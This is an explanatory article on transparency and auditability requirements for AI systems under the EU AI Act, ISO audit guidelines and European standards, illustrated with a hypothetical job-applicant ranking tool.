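# Transparency and auditability of AI systems in European standards and regulation

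## The European rules and standards for AI

European Union law sets conditions that certain AI systems must meet before a company may sell them, and it requires the company to keep evidence that the systems meet those conditions. The main law is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council, usually called the AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies directly in all 27 member states. European standards bodies write accompanying technical standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Much of EU law on AI concerns transparency, which means that relevant and understandable information about a system reaches the people who need it, and auditability, which means that an independent party can check a system and its records against stated criteria.

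The European Commission argues in its *AI Act* overview that rules are needed because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. This can make it hard to tell whether someone has been treated unfairly, for instance in hiring. Older laws offer some protection, but the Commission considers it insufficient.

### From guidelines to law

The EU began with advice. In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from a range of professions and interest groups, and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group put out a draft that December, received comments from more than 500 contributors, and published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group, describes the result: Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*,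 explains that trustworthy AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust, the last because well-meant systems can still do harm. Starting from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), the experts derived seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight.
2. Technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.
3. Privacy and data governance, including the quality and integrity of data.
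4. Transparency, including traceability, explainability and communication.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing.
7. Accountability, including auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, and redress.

The experts placed traceability under transparency and auditability under accountability. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a system's history from records. In practice, auditability depends heavily on it, because nobody can audit a system without records of what it did.

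The guidelines were voluntary. Smuha reports that the group added a list of concrete questions for developers so that the guidelines would not become an empty public-relations exercise. The questions help well-meaning developers but do little for anyone outside the company, because the guidelines gave outsiders no right to see the answers.

In 2021 the Commission proposed binding rules for AI. The Parliament and the Council, which together pass EU laws, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other systems. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most regulators elsewhere had kept to ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

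The Act keeps the seven requirements as non-binding principles in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. For high-risk systems, several of the requirements also have binding counterparts in the articles on data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Societal and environmental wellbeing has no binding counterpart, and the Act leaves it largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

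### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, requires disclosure for some systems, and leaves most of the rest alone. High-risk systems must meet its full set of product requirements. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, gives two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

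In a hypothetical example, a software company sells employers a tool that gives each job applicant a score from 0 to 100. The tool reads CVs and application forms and compares them with the job description and with records of earlier hires. A supermarket chain buys it to fill jobs in its shops and warehouses. Its recruiters see the applicants in order of score. They can reorder the list, but when 400 people apply for one job, they tend to open only the first 30 files.

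This tool belongs to Annex III. Point 4(a) of the list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, covers AI for recruitment and selection, including the filtering of job applications. The company might still hope for an exemption. Article 6 releases an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, including where it does not materially influence decisions, provided that it fits one of four descriptions:

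- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Since recruiters make the final choice, the company could argue that its scores are only preparation.

The argument fails because Article 6 denies the exemption to any Annex III system that profiles people, and scoring applicants from their personal data to predict how they would perform at work is profiling as EU data protection law defines it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* support the same conclusion, but their examples carry limited weight on their own because the guidelines are a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026. The examples on the Commission's *Employment*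 page include a matching and ranking tool very much like this one. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A tool that only organises CVs in a searchable database, or one that schedules interviews, does get the exemption.

A company cannot avoid a classification under the AI Act through careful labelling. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by reference to the provider's sales material as well as its instructions and technical documentation. If a brochure promises the five best candidates, a manual that calls the scores "for information only" does little to change the system's class.

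### Who has which duties

The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the Act's definitions of the legal roles. The **provider**, here the software company, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The **deployer**, here the supermarket chain, is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. One organisation can be both. If the chain had commissioned a ranking tool for itself and put it into service under its own name, it would also have the provider's duties.

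Before a system is sold or used, it must undergo a **conformity assessment**, the procedure that shows it meets the requirements. For some systems, the assessment must involve a **notified body**, an independent assessor designated by a state. Within Annex III, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, so the software company assesses its own tool. Once a system is on the market, a public body in each country, the **market surveillance authority**, checks and enforces compliance.

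Auditing a high-risk system depends on duties spread across the Act, which has no article titled "auditability". These ten articles matter most.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation, which the provider draws up before sale and keeps up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically |
| 13 | Information that lets deployers interpret the system's output and use it properly |
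| 17 | A quality management system: the provider's written policies and procedures for compliance |
| 18 | Retention of the provider's documentation for ten years |
| 19 | Retention of the logs under the provider's control, for at least six months |
| 43 | Conformity assessment |
| 49 | Registration in an EU database |
| 72 | Monitoring by the provider of how the system performs in use |
| 74 | Market surveillance, including authorities' access to documentation and data |

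Most of these duties fall on the provider, here the software company, which produces most of the evidence an auditor would ask for first. The supermarket chain will hold some of the evidence too, such as records of what its recruiters did with the scores.

### How a standard gains legal force

The Act's requirements are deliberately general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but does not give a figure or define accuracy for a tool that ranks job applicants, where it could mean agreement with past recruiters or later performance in the job. In EU product law, legislation has long set essential requirements, which are the results a product must achieve, while standards supply the technical detail and can change as the technology does.

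A harmonised standard acquires legal effect in several steps. First, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it. For the AI Act, it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, including logging, information for users, accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, with experts from industry, academia and civil society. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but do not draft. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act. If the text reflects the law accurately, the Commission cites it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette.

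A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The Commission put this more strongly in a reply that the European Ombudsman published, writing that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That is true only as a starting point, since the Commission's own answers also refer to public authorities disproving conformity.

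The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), and each cited standard is to carry an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. The first standard the Commission cited, on 14 October 2026, covers quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the software company follows it, the law presumes that the company's management procedures comply with the Act, but not that the ranking tool is accurate.

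Even well-known standards have no such effect without a citation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is likely to cause confusion because a supplier can show a customer a certificate for it. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it requested a separate European standard. The supermarket chain may learn something useful about its supplier from an ISO certificate, but the certificate does not shift the burden of proof.

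Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet the requirements by another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough, without the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standards. This makes a considerable difference to a small company trying to interpret a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy", which is why late standards could delay the law.

### When the rules apply

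The Act takes effect in stages. Its first eight bans began to apply in February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate or child sexual abuse material, follows in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. On 8 July 2026, the EU changed these dates through Regulation 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

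| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave two main reasons for postponing the rules. The standards were late, and so were the guidance and the common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt itself) that might have stood in for them. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements the system depends on. According to the recitals, applying the rules on time would have raised compliance costs by more than keeping the original date could justify.

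According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their initial deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. By that update, they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on whether the remaining standards are ready.

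The recitals present the amendments as easing compliance without lowering the level of protection the Act seeks. This fairly describes the requirements, most of which stay in place. It is less convincing for an applicant rejected through the use of a ranking tool in spring 2027. Data protection and discrimination law still protect that applicant, but the Act does not yet require the provider to have documentation or logs that would help prove a case.

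A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The recital was evidently written for manufactured goods, where "type" and "unit" have settled meanings, and it does not explain how much retraining or updating counts as a significant change to the design of software. A company with a ranking tool already on sale therefore has some reason to describe its updates as minor. The exemption does not cover the invented tool, because the software company first puts it on the market in January 2028, so the full set of duties applies from the first sale.

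## What auditability means and how it differs from transparency

Auditability means that someone outside the development team can use a company's records to find out whether its claims are true. The records that the AI Act requires the software company to keep are useful for verification only if they allow this. Auditability overlaps with transparency because an auditor needs information, but the information only has to reach the auditor. A company that publishes very little can therefore still make a thorough audit possible, and publishing a great deal does not guarantee that an audit can be done.

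### What an audit needs

The most widely used definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far the audited organisation meets the audit criteria. Europe approved the guidelines without changes as the European standard EN ISO 19011:2026, according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2026).

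ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes. ISO allows their use in other audits if those in charge pay special attention to the competence the auditors need and to the audit's objectives. An audit of the ranking tool would need at least one person who can judge, for example, whether the company's test data resemble real job applications. The guidelines contain advice rather than requirements, so a company that follows them gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

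ISO's definition of an audit includes criteria, evidence and an independent auditor. An auditable system needs all three. It also needs to give the auditor access, which the definition does not mention, because the auditor cannot gather evidence without it.

Suppose the software company tells the supermarket chain that its tool treats older applicants fairly. That claim is too vague to audit. The company first has to commit to something specific, for instance that qualified applicants over 50 reach the first 30 places at least 90% as often as younger ones. ISO calls such requirements audit criteria, and they can come from laws, contracts, industry standards or a company's own policies. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on auditing software that contains AI, divides them into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles. In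 practice these categories overlap, since auditors who check legal compliance usually use technical methods to collect evidence.

Evidence has to be relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The company's statement that it tested the tool on older applicants is another claim, but if it also keeps the test applications, the scores and the tool's version number, someone else can repeat the test. Some information can only be partly verified, and the January 2025 draft of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) leaves auditors to judge how far they can rely on it. Under the draft, they would also work mostly from samples. An auditor with two weeks and 60,000 job applications will read a few hundred, and the reliability of the conclusion depends on how well those were chosen.

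Auditors may not get access to the evidence, even when it is excellent. According to ISO's draft, the people planning an audit should first establish whether it is feasible, which depends on sufficient information, enough time and the cooperation of the organisation under audit. An audit of the ranking tool needs the cooperation of both the software company, which holds the training data and test results, and the supermarket chain, which holds the real applications and the record of which files its recruiters opened. If only the software company cooperates, the auditor can check how the tool performs in tests but not what happens to the people who apply for jobs in the shops.

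Under the draft, auditors should be independent of the audited activity "wherever practicable" and free from bias and conflicts of interest in all cases. The engineers who built the tool are therefore poor candidates. ISO does accept internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, as well as audits by customers, independent bodies or public authorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes stricter rules for auditing the companies with the most advanced AI. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and observe waiting periods when moving between industry and auditing, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

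Strength in one of these areas cannot make up for weakness in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) builds this into a grading scheme for audits of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each audit gets separate grades for who audits whom, how much technology the auditing side shares with the audited system, and the quality of the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a highly respected auditor cannot compensate for worthless evidence, as could happen with an average.

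A missing record also has a different effect from a bad one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five questions that an auditor of an AI agent must be able to answer:

- What happened?
- In what context did it happen?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Who was responsible?
- Can the auditor trust the evidence?

If a record that the auditor needs to assess one of the criteria is missing, the assessment becomes undecidable. For example, if the company lost all its ranking tool records for March 2028, an auditor could not conclude whether the tool had treated that month's applicants well or badly. A company with something to hide may prefer an undecided audit to a failed one. Making record-keeping a criterion in its own right, as the AI Act does, addresses this problem because missing records then count as a failure, whatever they would have shown.

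### Where the European guidelines place the two ideas

In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission endorsed the seven requirements in the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines. Under transparency, it wanted developers to document a system's decisions and the process behind them, including how the data was gathered and labelled. It also wanted them to log those decisions and that process, explain decisions as far as possible, and disclose the system's limitations. Under accountability, it called for internal and external auditors to assess systems and for evaluation reports to be available. It considered external audits especially important for systems that affect fundamental rights.

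The experts turned these ideas into practical questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which they published in July 2020 after a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. Under transparency, the questions on traceability ask whether the organisation has taken measures, over the system's whole life, to do the following:

- trace which data the system used for a particular decision or recommendation;
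- trace which model or rules led to it;
- assess the quality of the input data continuously;
- assess the quality of the outputs continuously;
- log the decisions or recommendations adequately.

On explainability, the experts ask whether the organisation has explained the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps surveying them to see if they understand. On communication, they ask what users learn about the system's purpose, limitations and error rates.

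Only two questions, both under accountability, cover auditability. One is whether the organisation has set up mechanisms that make audits easier, such as traceability of the development process, records of where the training data came from, and logs of the system's processes and outcomes. The other is whether independent third parties can audit the system.

Traceability thus appears in both places and involves largely the same records, but who can use them, and for what, differs. The tool is traceable if an engineer at the software company can look up which version of it gave an applicant 41 points on 3 March. It becomes auditable in this respect when an outsider can obtain the same record, confirm that nobody has altered it, and compare it with a criterion.

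The 2019 guidelines and the 2020 list are compatible on secrecy, though they appear to conflict, because a company can disclose information to an auditor without making it public. The Commission's summary of the guidelines includes "business model transparency", meaning explanations of why an organisation uses a system and how far the system shapes its decisions. In the list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI states that auditability does not necessarily require a company to make information about its business model or intellectual property openly available. An auditor can inspect source code and training data in confidence (confidentiality is one of ISO's principles of auditing) and report only the findings. *Show Me You Comply* explores a more radical option, zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

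The list's obvious weakness as a guide to auditability is that organisations use it to assess themselves. The experts state in a disclaimer that they do not guarantee the compliance of any system assessed with it. A "yes" to the question about independent third parties is also an unverified claim. To get a meaningful answer, a company could give an outsider the records of an application from several months ago and see whether that person can reconstruct the score.

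### Whether explainability belongs in the definition

Researchers disagree about whether a system has to be understandable to count as auditable. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. They define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability makes its technical and decision-making processes understandable to people. Auditability is the system's capacity to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". The system here includes the processes by which people develop, test and maintain it.

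*TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, by contrast defines an auditable system as one that makes visible what it knows, how it reasons and which values or biases might influence its outputs. Schools and universities would have to be able to inspect all of this through independent third parties rather than through interfaces the vendor controls.

Requiring independent inspection fits ISO's definition of an audit well, but requiring visible reasoning fits it less well because it makes one possible audit criterion part of the meaning of auditability. A school can reasonably include visible reasoning in its criteria for a tutoring system. If the definition of auditability requires it, however, no unexplainable system is auditable, even one whose developers kept perfect records and invited every inspector who asked. Such a system can be auditable under the definition that Verma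 and colleagues use, which is more useful here.

Verma and colleagues still describe explainability as a critical contributing factor and count the opacity of complex models among the significant barriers to AI audits. Explainability can be very helpful without being indispensable. If the ranking tool's explanations show that it takes points off for gaps in employment, an auditor knows to look first at parents returning to work. Without explanations, the auditor might need many more tests to find the same problem, or might miss it.

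### Four cases

The differences between these properties are clearest in simplified cases. The table below has separate columns for traceability and explainability, so transparency there means only that relevant information reaches people outside the company.

| System | Transparency | Traceability | Explainability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code with no development records | Partial: outsiders can read the code | No, for its development | Depends on the code | Only for what tests of the running system can settle |
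| Opaque neural network with full records and tests | Yes, for anyone who receives the records | Yes | No | Yes, for most criteria |
| System that explains each output but keeps no logs | Partial: users see the explanations | No, for past outputs | Yes, if the explanations are accurate | Only for its present behaviour |
| Well-documented system whose owner refuses access | No | Yes, inside the company | Outsiders cannot tell | Not for anyone the owner can shut out |

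Publishing code can help outsiders considerably. Verma and colleagues report that Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the software that cropped pictures for previews often favoured white faces over Black ones. The company published the algorithm and held a contest for finding biases in it. Outside researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed the problem, and the company stopped using the software for most previews. The outsiders succeeded because they could run the system and examine its results. Code alone would have helped them much less if the behaviour they were studying depended on parts the company had not released. This is often the case with machine learning, because a system's behaviour comes largely from numerical values set during training. Published code also leaves questions about development open. An auditor of the ranking tool could not learn from it where the records of earlier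 hires came from, or whether anyone had checked them for errors.

A neural network computes its output using a very large number of numerical values called weights. Usually, nobody can tell from the weights why a CV-scoring tool gave one CV 41 and another 60. Good records make up for much of this, because an auditor can use them to check how the developers selected the training data, whether the version they tested is the version on sale, and how often the tool makes mistakes with applicants of different ages.

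A system that explains each output but keeps no logs may look the most open of the four to an applicant, who receives a message attributing the low score to a lack of warehouse experience. Six months later, an auditor could not find out which version of the tool had run, what information it had received, or even whether it had sent that message. The explanation may also be wrong, and the auditor could not check it without the missing logs. *Who Audits Whom* assigns an agent's own account of its actions the lowest grade of evidence, and the ranking tool's explanation of its own output deserves similar caution.

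A company that keeps all the records could answer most of the experts' questions on traceability satisfactorily and still refuse auditors access. According to Verma and colleagues, organisations sometimes obscure their processes to keep external auditors out, citing trade secrets. Under ISO's draft, if documents do not arrive in the planned time, the audit team leader informs the audited organisation and whoever manages the audit programme, and a decision follows on whether to continue or suspend the audit. The auditors should also report any significant obstacles they met. They cannot declare that the system fails the criteria they were unable to check.

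A consultant hired by a supermarket chain to audit an AI tool has to ask the software company for its documentation, and the company can refuse. A market surveillance authority can demand the same documentation under the AI Act. The tool may therefore be auditable for the authority but not for the consultant. The chain could improve its position by writing a right to audit into the purchase contract.

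### Auditing a system that nobody can explain

Many of the most capable AI systems are opaque, so it matters a good deal whether the case of the neural network with full records really holds up. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. To audit a system is to compare verifiable evidence with stated criteria.
2. An independent auditor can therefore audit a system against a criterion if the auditor can get enough evidence to decide whether the system meets it.
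3. For many criteria, the evidence concerns what the developers did, what data the system received, what outputs it gave, and how often those outputs were wrong.
4. People can collect and verify such evidence without knowing why the system gave any particular output.

An independent auditor can therefore audit an unexplainable system against those criteria. The first premise restates ISO's definition and the second only spells out what it implies, so the conclusion depends mostly on the other premises.

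The AI Act gives some support to the claim about criteria. Its duties on documentation, logging and quality management concern records and procedures, so an auditor can check whether the software company fulfilled them without understanding any individual score.

Real audits support the claim about evidence. Verma and colleagues report that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The two researchers ran a diverse set of faces through products from IBM, Microsoft and a third company and compared the error rates. IBM's software was wrong for about 35% of dark-skinned women and 1% of light-skinned men. Because the method relied on inputs and outputs, they did not need an explanation of how the software reached its answers.

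COMPAS is a more mixed case because it could be audited against some criteria but not others. American courts used this tool to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, and its developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016, journalists at the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with what the defendants later did. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed that the tool was biased. Verma and colleagues present COMPAS as an example of auditability gone wrong, which is only partly right. The journalists could measure error rates, but neither they nor the defendants could check how the formula weighed each factor.

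The argument is most vulnerable on this difference between criteria. It covers only "many" of them, and a critic can reply that the others matter most to the people affected. Some criteria concern the reasons for a decision. Discrimination law forbids an employer to treat an applicant worse because of age. Suppose a 58-year-old applicant scores 41 and no recruiter opens the file. The auditor may find that applicants over 50 do well on average, but this does not settle whether the tool marked down this applicant for being 58. An audit that cannot establish the reasons for a decision may miss what the rejected applicant wants to know. The High-Level Expert Group itself wanted organisations to explain decisions, as far as possible, so that people could contest them, and European law contains some duties to explain.

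The objection is serious, but how much it proves depends on what the criterion requires. If age must not influence the score, the auditor can test for that directly by changing the date of birth and graduation year in the 58-year-old's application and running it through the same version of the tool. If the score rises from 41 to 63, information about age made a difference, regardless of how the network produced the score. The test requires a stored copy of the application, the old version of the tool and permission to run it, so it depends on records and access rather than explainability.

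A score that stays at 41 would prove less, because a CV can also reveal age through thirty years of jobs or the names of discontinued software. The auditor cannot remove all of these clues without removing real experience.

Other criteria require the company to give an explanation. An auditor can check whether the company gave one and whether it matches the way the tool behaves. If the company has none to give because the tool is opaque, the auditor can still complete the audit, but the tool fails it because the criterion is not met.

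The objection holds for criteria that no available test can decide. The network might give lower scores to people with long careers because it treats them as overqualified, or because a long career is a sign of age, and it may be impossible to tell from the outside which explanation is right. An auditor would then have to report that the evidence was inconclusive. The tool is not auditable against a criterion that depends on this distinction, even if it is auditable against every other one. A claim that a system is "auditable" is therefore incomplete unless it names the criteria.

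The experts outlined a response to this problem in 2020. Where nobody can explain why a model produced an output, they suggest that traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities may substitute for an explanation, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. They add that the need for explanation depends on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. The condition about rights is hard to meet, because the opacity that makes a substitute necessary can also prevent an auditor from confirming that the system respects them. An open question about age discrimination is hard to accept in a tool that largely determines whose applications get read. The software company might do better to use a simpler scoring model that it can explain, even if that model ranks applicants somewhat less accurately.

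## What must be disclosed, and to whom

Transparency depends on who receives the information and whether they can use it. Developers may be able to explain a simple scoring model in full, but applicants still won't understand it if the explanation never leaves the company. A table of error rates may help an employer choose between two products, but it does little for a 58-year-old applicant who wants to know why nobody called. The AI Act therefore requires different disclosures for organisations that use an AI system, people who encounter AI or its output, people affected by a decision, and the public. It has no general duty of openness. Authorities can see far more in a confidential technical file.

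### Sorting information by subject and audience

ISO/IEC 12792, a standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), classifies what an organisation could disclose about an AI system. Its final draft, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines transparency as the "property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Which information is relevant depends on the stakeholder. A customer needs to know whether the system suits their situation, while an auditor needs to assess whether it meets the requirements.

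The standard sorts information by subject into four levels. The right-hand column below applies them to the ranking tool.

| Level | Subjects include | Example for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, the environment | How the tool changes recruiters' work |
| System | Intended purposes, limitations, precluded uses, logging | A warning not to use it for dismissals |
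| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, data used | Whether gaps in employment affect the score |
| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Which employers supplied the records of earlier hires |

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), an earlier draft, explains that datasets have their own level partly because developers can reuse one dataset in several systems. A separate part of the standard covers stakeholders and their needs, and each item's description includes its relevance to their aims. For example, the recruiters' trade union might care most about the context level, and a data scientist at the supermarket chain about the model. Between the two drafts, the committee added a passage on constraints on disclosure, which suggests that it did not expect every audience to receive everything.

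A taxonomy gives companies a common vocabulary, so that two suppliers who describe a "functional limitation" mean the same kind of thing, but it does not oblige either of them to disclose one. Requirements are to come from prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard (hence the prefix "prEN") that forms the transparency part of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to its abstract, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Until the Commission cites a finished version, a provider that follows the draft gets no presumption of conformity.

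In 2025, ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, published *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224), a specification for those who design and implement AI systems. It may be useful engineering guidance, but it has no special legal effect under the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, rather than ETSI, for the Act's standards.

### Organisations that use a system

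Deployers get the most detailed disclosure outside the authorities. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's copy of the Act, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These have to cover at least:

- who the provider is and how to contact it;
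- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect, including the metrics for accuracy and any known circumstances that could change these results;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse;
- measures for human oversight;
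- the computing resources and maintenance the system needs, and its expected lifetime;
- any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance at the time of the conformity assessment.

Other items are qualified. The provider describes the system's performance for particular groups of people, and the training and test data, "when appropriate". It describes the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". An opaque system with no such ability can therefore satisfy this item without any explanation of individual scores, provided that deployers can still interpret and use its output properly.

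The qualification about groups matters more for a hiring tool. The Act classes recruitment as high-risk largely because of discrimination, so the software company would struggle to argue that results by age or sex are inappropriate. But the company makes that judgement first, and a customer who receives instructions without those results may not realise anything is missing.

Good instructions can still change what a customer does. Suppose the software company reports that its tool put pairs of applicants in the same order as experienced recruiters 87% of the time. The chain then knows that "accuracy" here means agreement with recruiters, whose own judgement may be poor. Suppose the company also warns in the instructions that it tested the tool mainly on office jobs and that scores are less reliable for very short CVs. Many warehouse applicants have short CVs, so the chain might use the tool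 only for head office jobs, or ask for further tests before it buys.

An auditor can also check the customer against the instructions, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow them. If the oversight measures include reading a random sample of low-ranked applications, the auditor can check whether the chain's recruiters did so. Recruiters who open only the first 30 files would fail that check, even if the tool is accurate.

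### People who encounter AI or its output

Article 50 covers situations in which people might not realise that AI is involved. It applies to many systems that are not high-risk and has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide it into four duties.

| Who must act | Type of AI | Duty |
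|---|---|---|
| Provider | Systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| Provider | Systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it is detectable as AI-generated |
| Deployer | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to the system |
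| Deployer | Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content |

Each duty has exceptions. For example, providers do not have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and publishers do not have to label AI-generated text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility.

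Article 50 largely does not apply to the ranking tool. The duty concerning interaction applies only to a two-way exchange between the system and a person, and the Commission excludes decision-support systems that run in the background and only show their output to a user. Applicants fill in a form and never interact with the tool itself. The tool's score is a short sequence of numbers, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes from the duty to mark generated content.

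Small additions could change this. If the software company adds a chatbot that asks applicants which shifts they can work, it must design the chatbot so that applicants know they are dealing with AI. If it adds an AI agent that arranges interviews by email, the Commission says the agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. This duty does not apply if a recruiter properly reviews and sends the messages, but it still applies if a recruiter merely could intervene.

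A violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The required disclosures are limited. The Commission points out that Article 50 entitles people exposed to an emotion recognition system to know that it is operating, but not its purpose. Such a notice can prevent deception and help people decide how much to trust what they see, but it contains no information about whether the system works.

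### People affected by a decision

Article 26 requires the notice that matters most to applicants. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, deployers must inform people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If the supermarket chain later uses the ranking tool for internal promotions, it should first tell a cashier who wants to become a supervisor.

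An applicant who knows about the tool can then ask for an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's copy of the Act, gives this right to people if:

1. a deployer makes a decision about them on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
2. the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way;
3. they consider that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

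The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This duty applies even if a recruiter made the final choice, as long as the decision was based on the system's output. The supermarket chain must provide the explanation, although the software company knows far more about the scores. The quality of the explanation will depend partly on the instructions the chain received. If it knows only that 41 is a low score, it cannot explain much.

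Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people subject to certain automated decisions a related right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Traditionally, this concerned decisions that a machine made alone, but in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the concept to a credit agency's automated score when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under that judgment, the applicant ranked 212th out of 400, whose file no recruiter opened, has a good argument that the score in effect made the decision. An applicant ranked 12th, whom a recruiter interviewed and rejected, has a weaker argument and may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act.

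Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide the same right. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. This criticism seems fair for fully automated decisions but is less persuasive for hiring, where a person usually makes the final choice and the GDPR right may not apply.

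BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, it is inadequate to tell a rejected job applicant that "our system assessed your profile as a weaker match". An explanation that the tool found no experience of warehouse work is much better, because an applicant who spent six years in a warehouse can point to the mistake.

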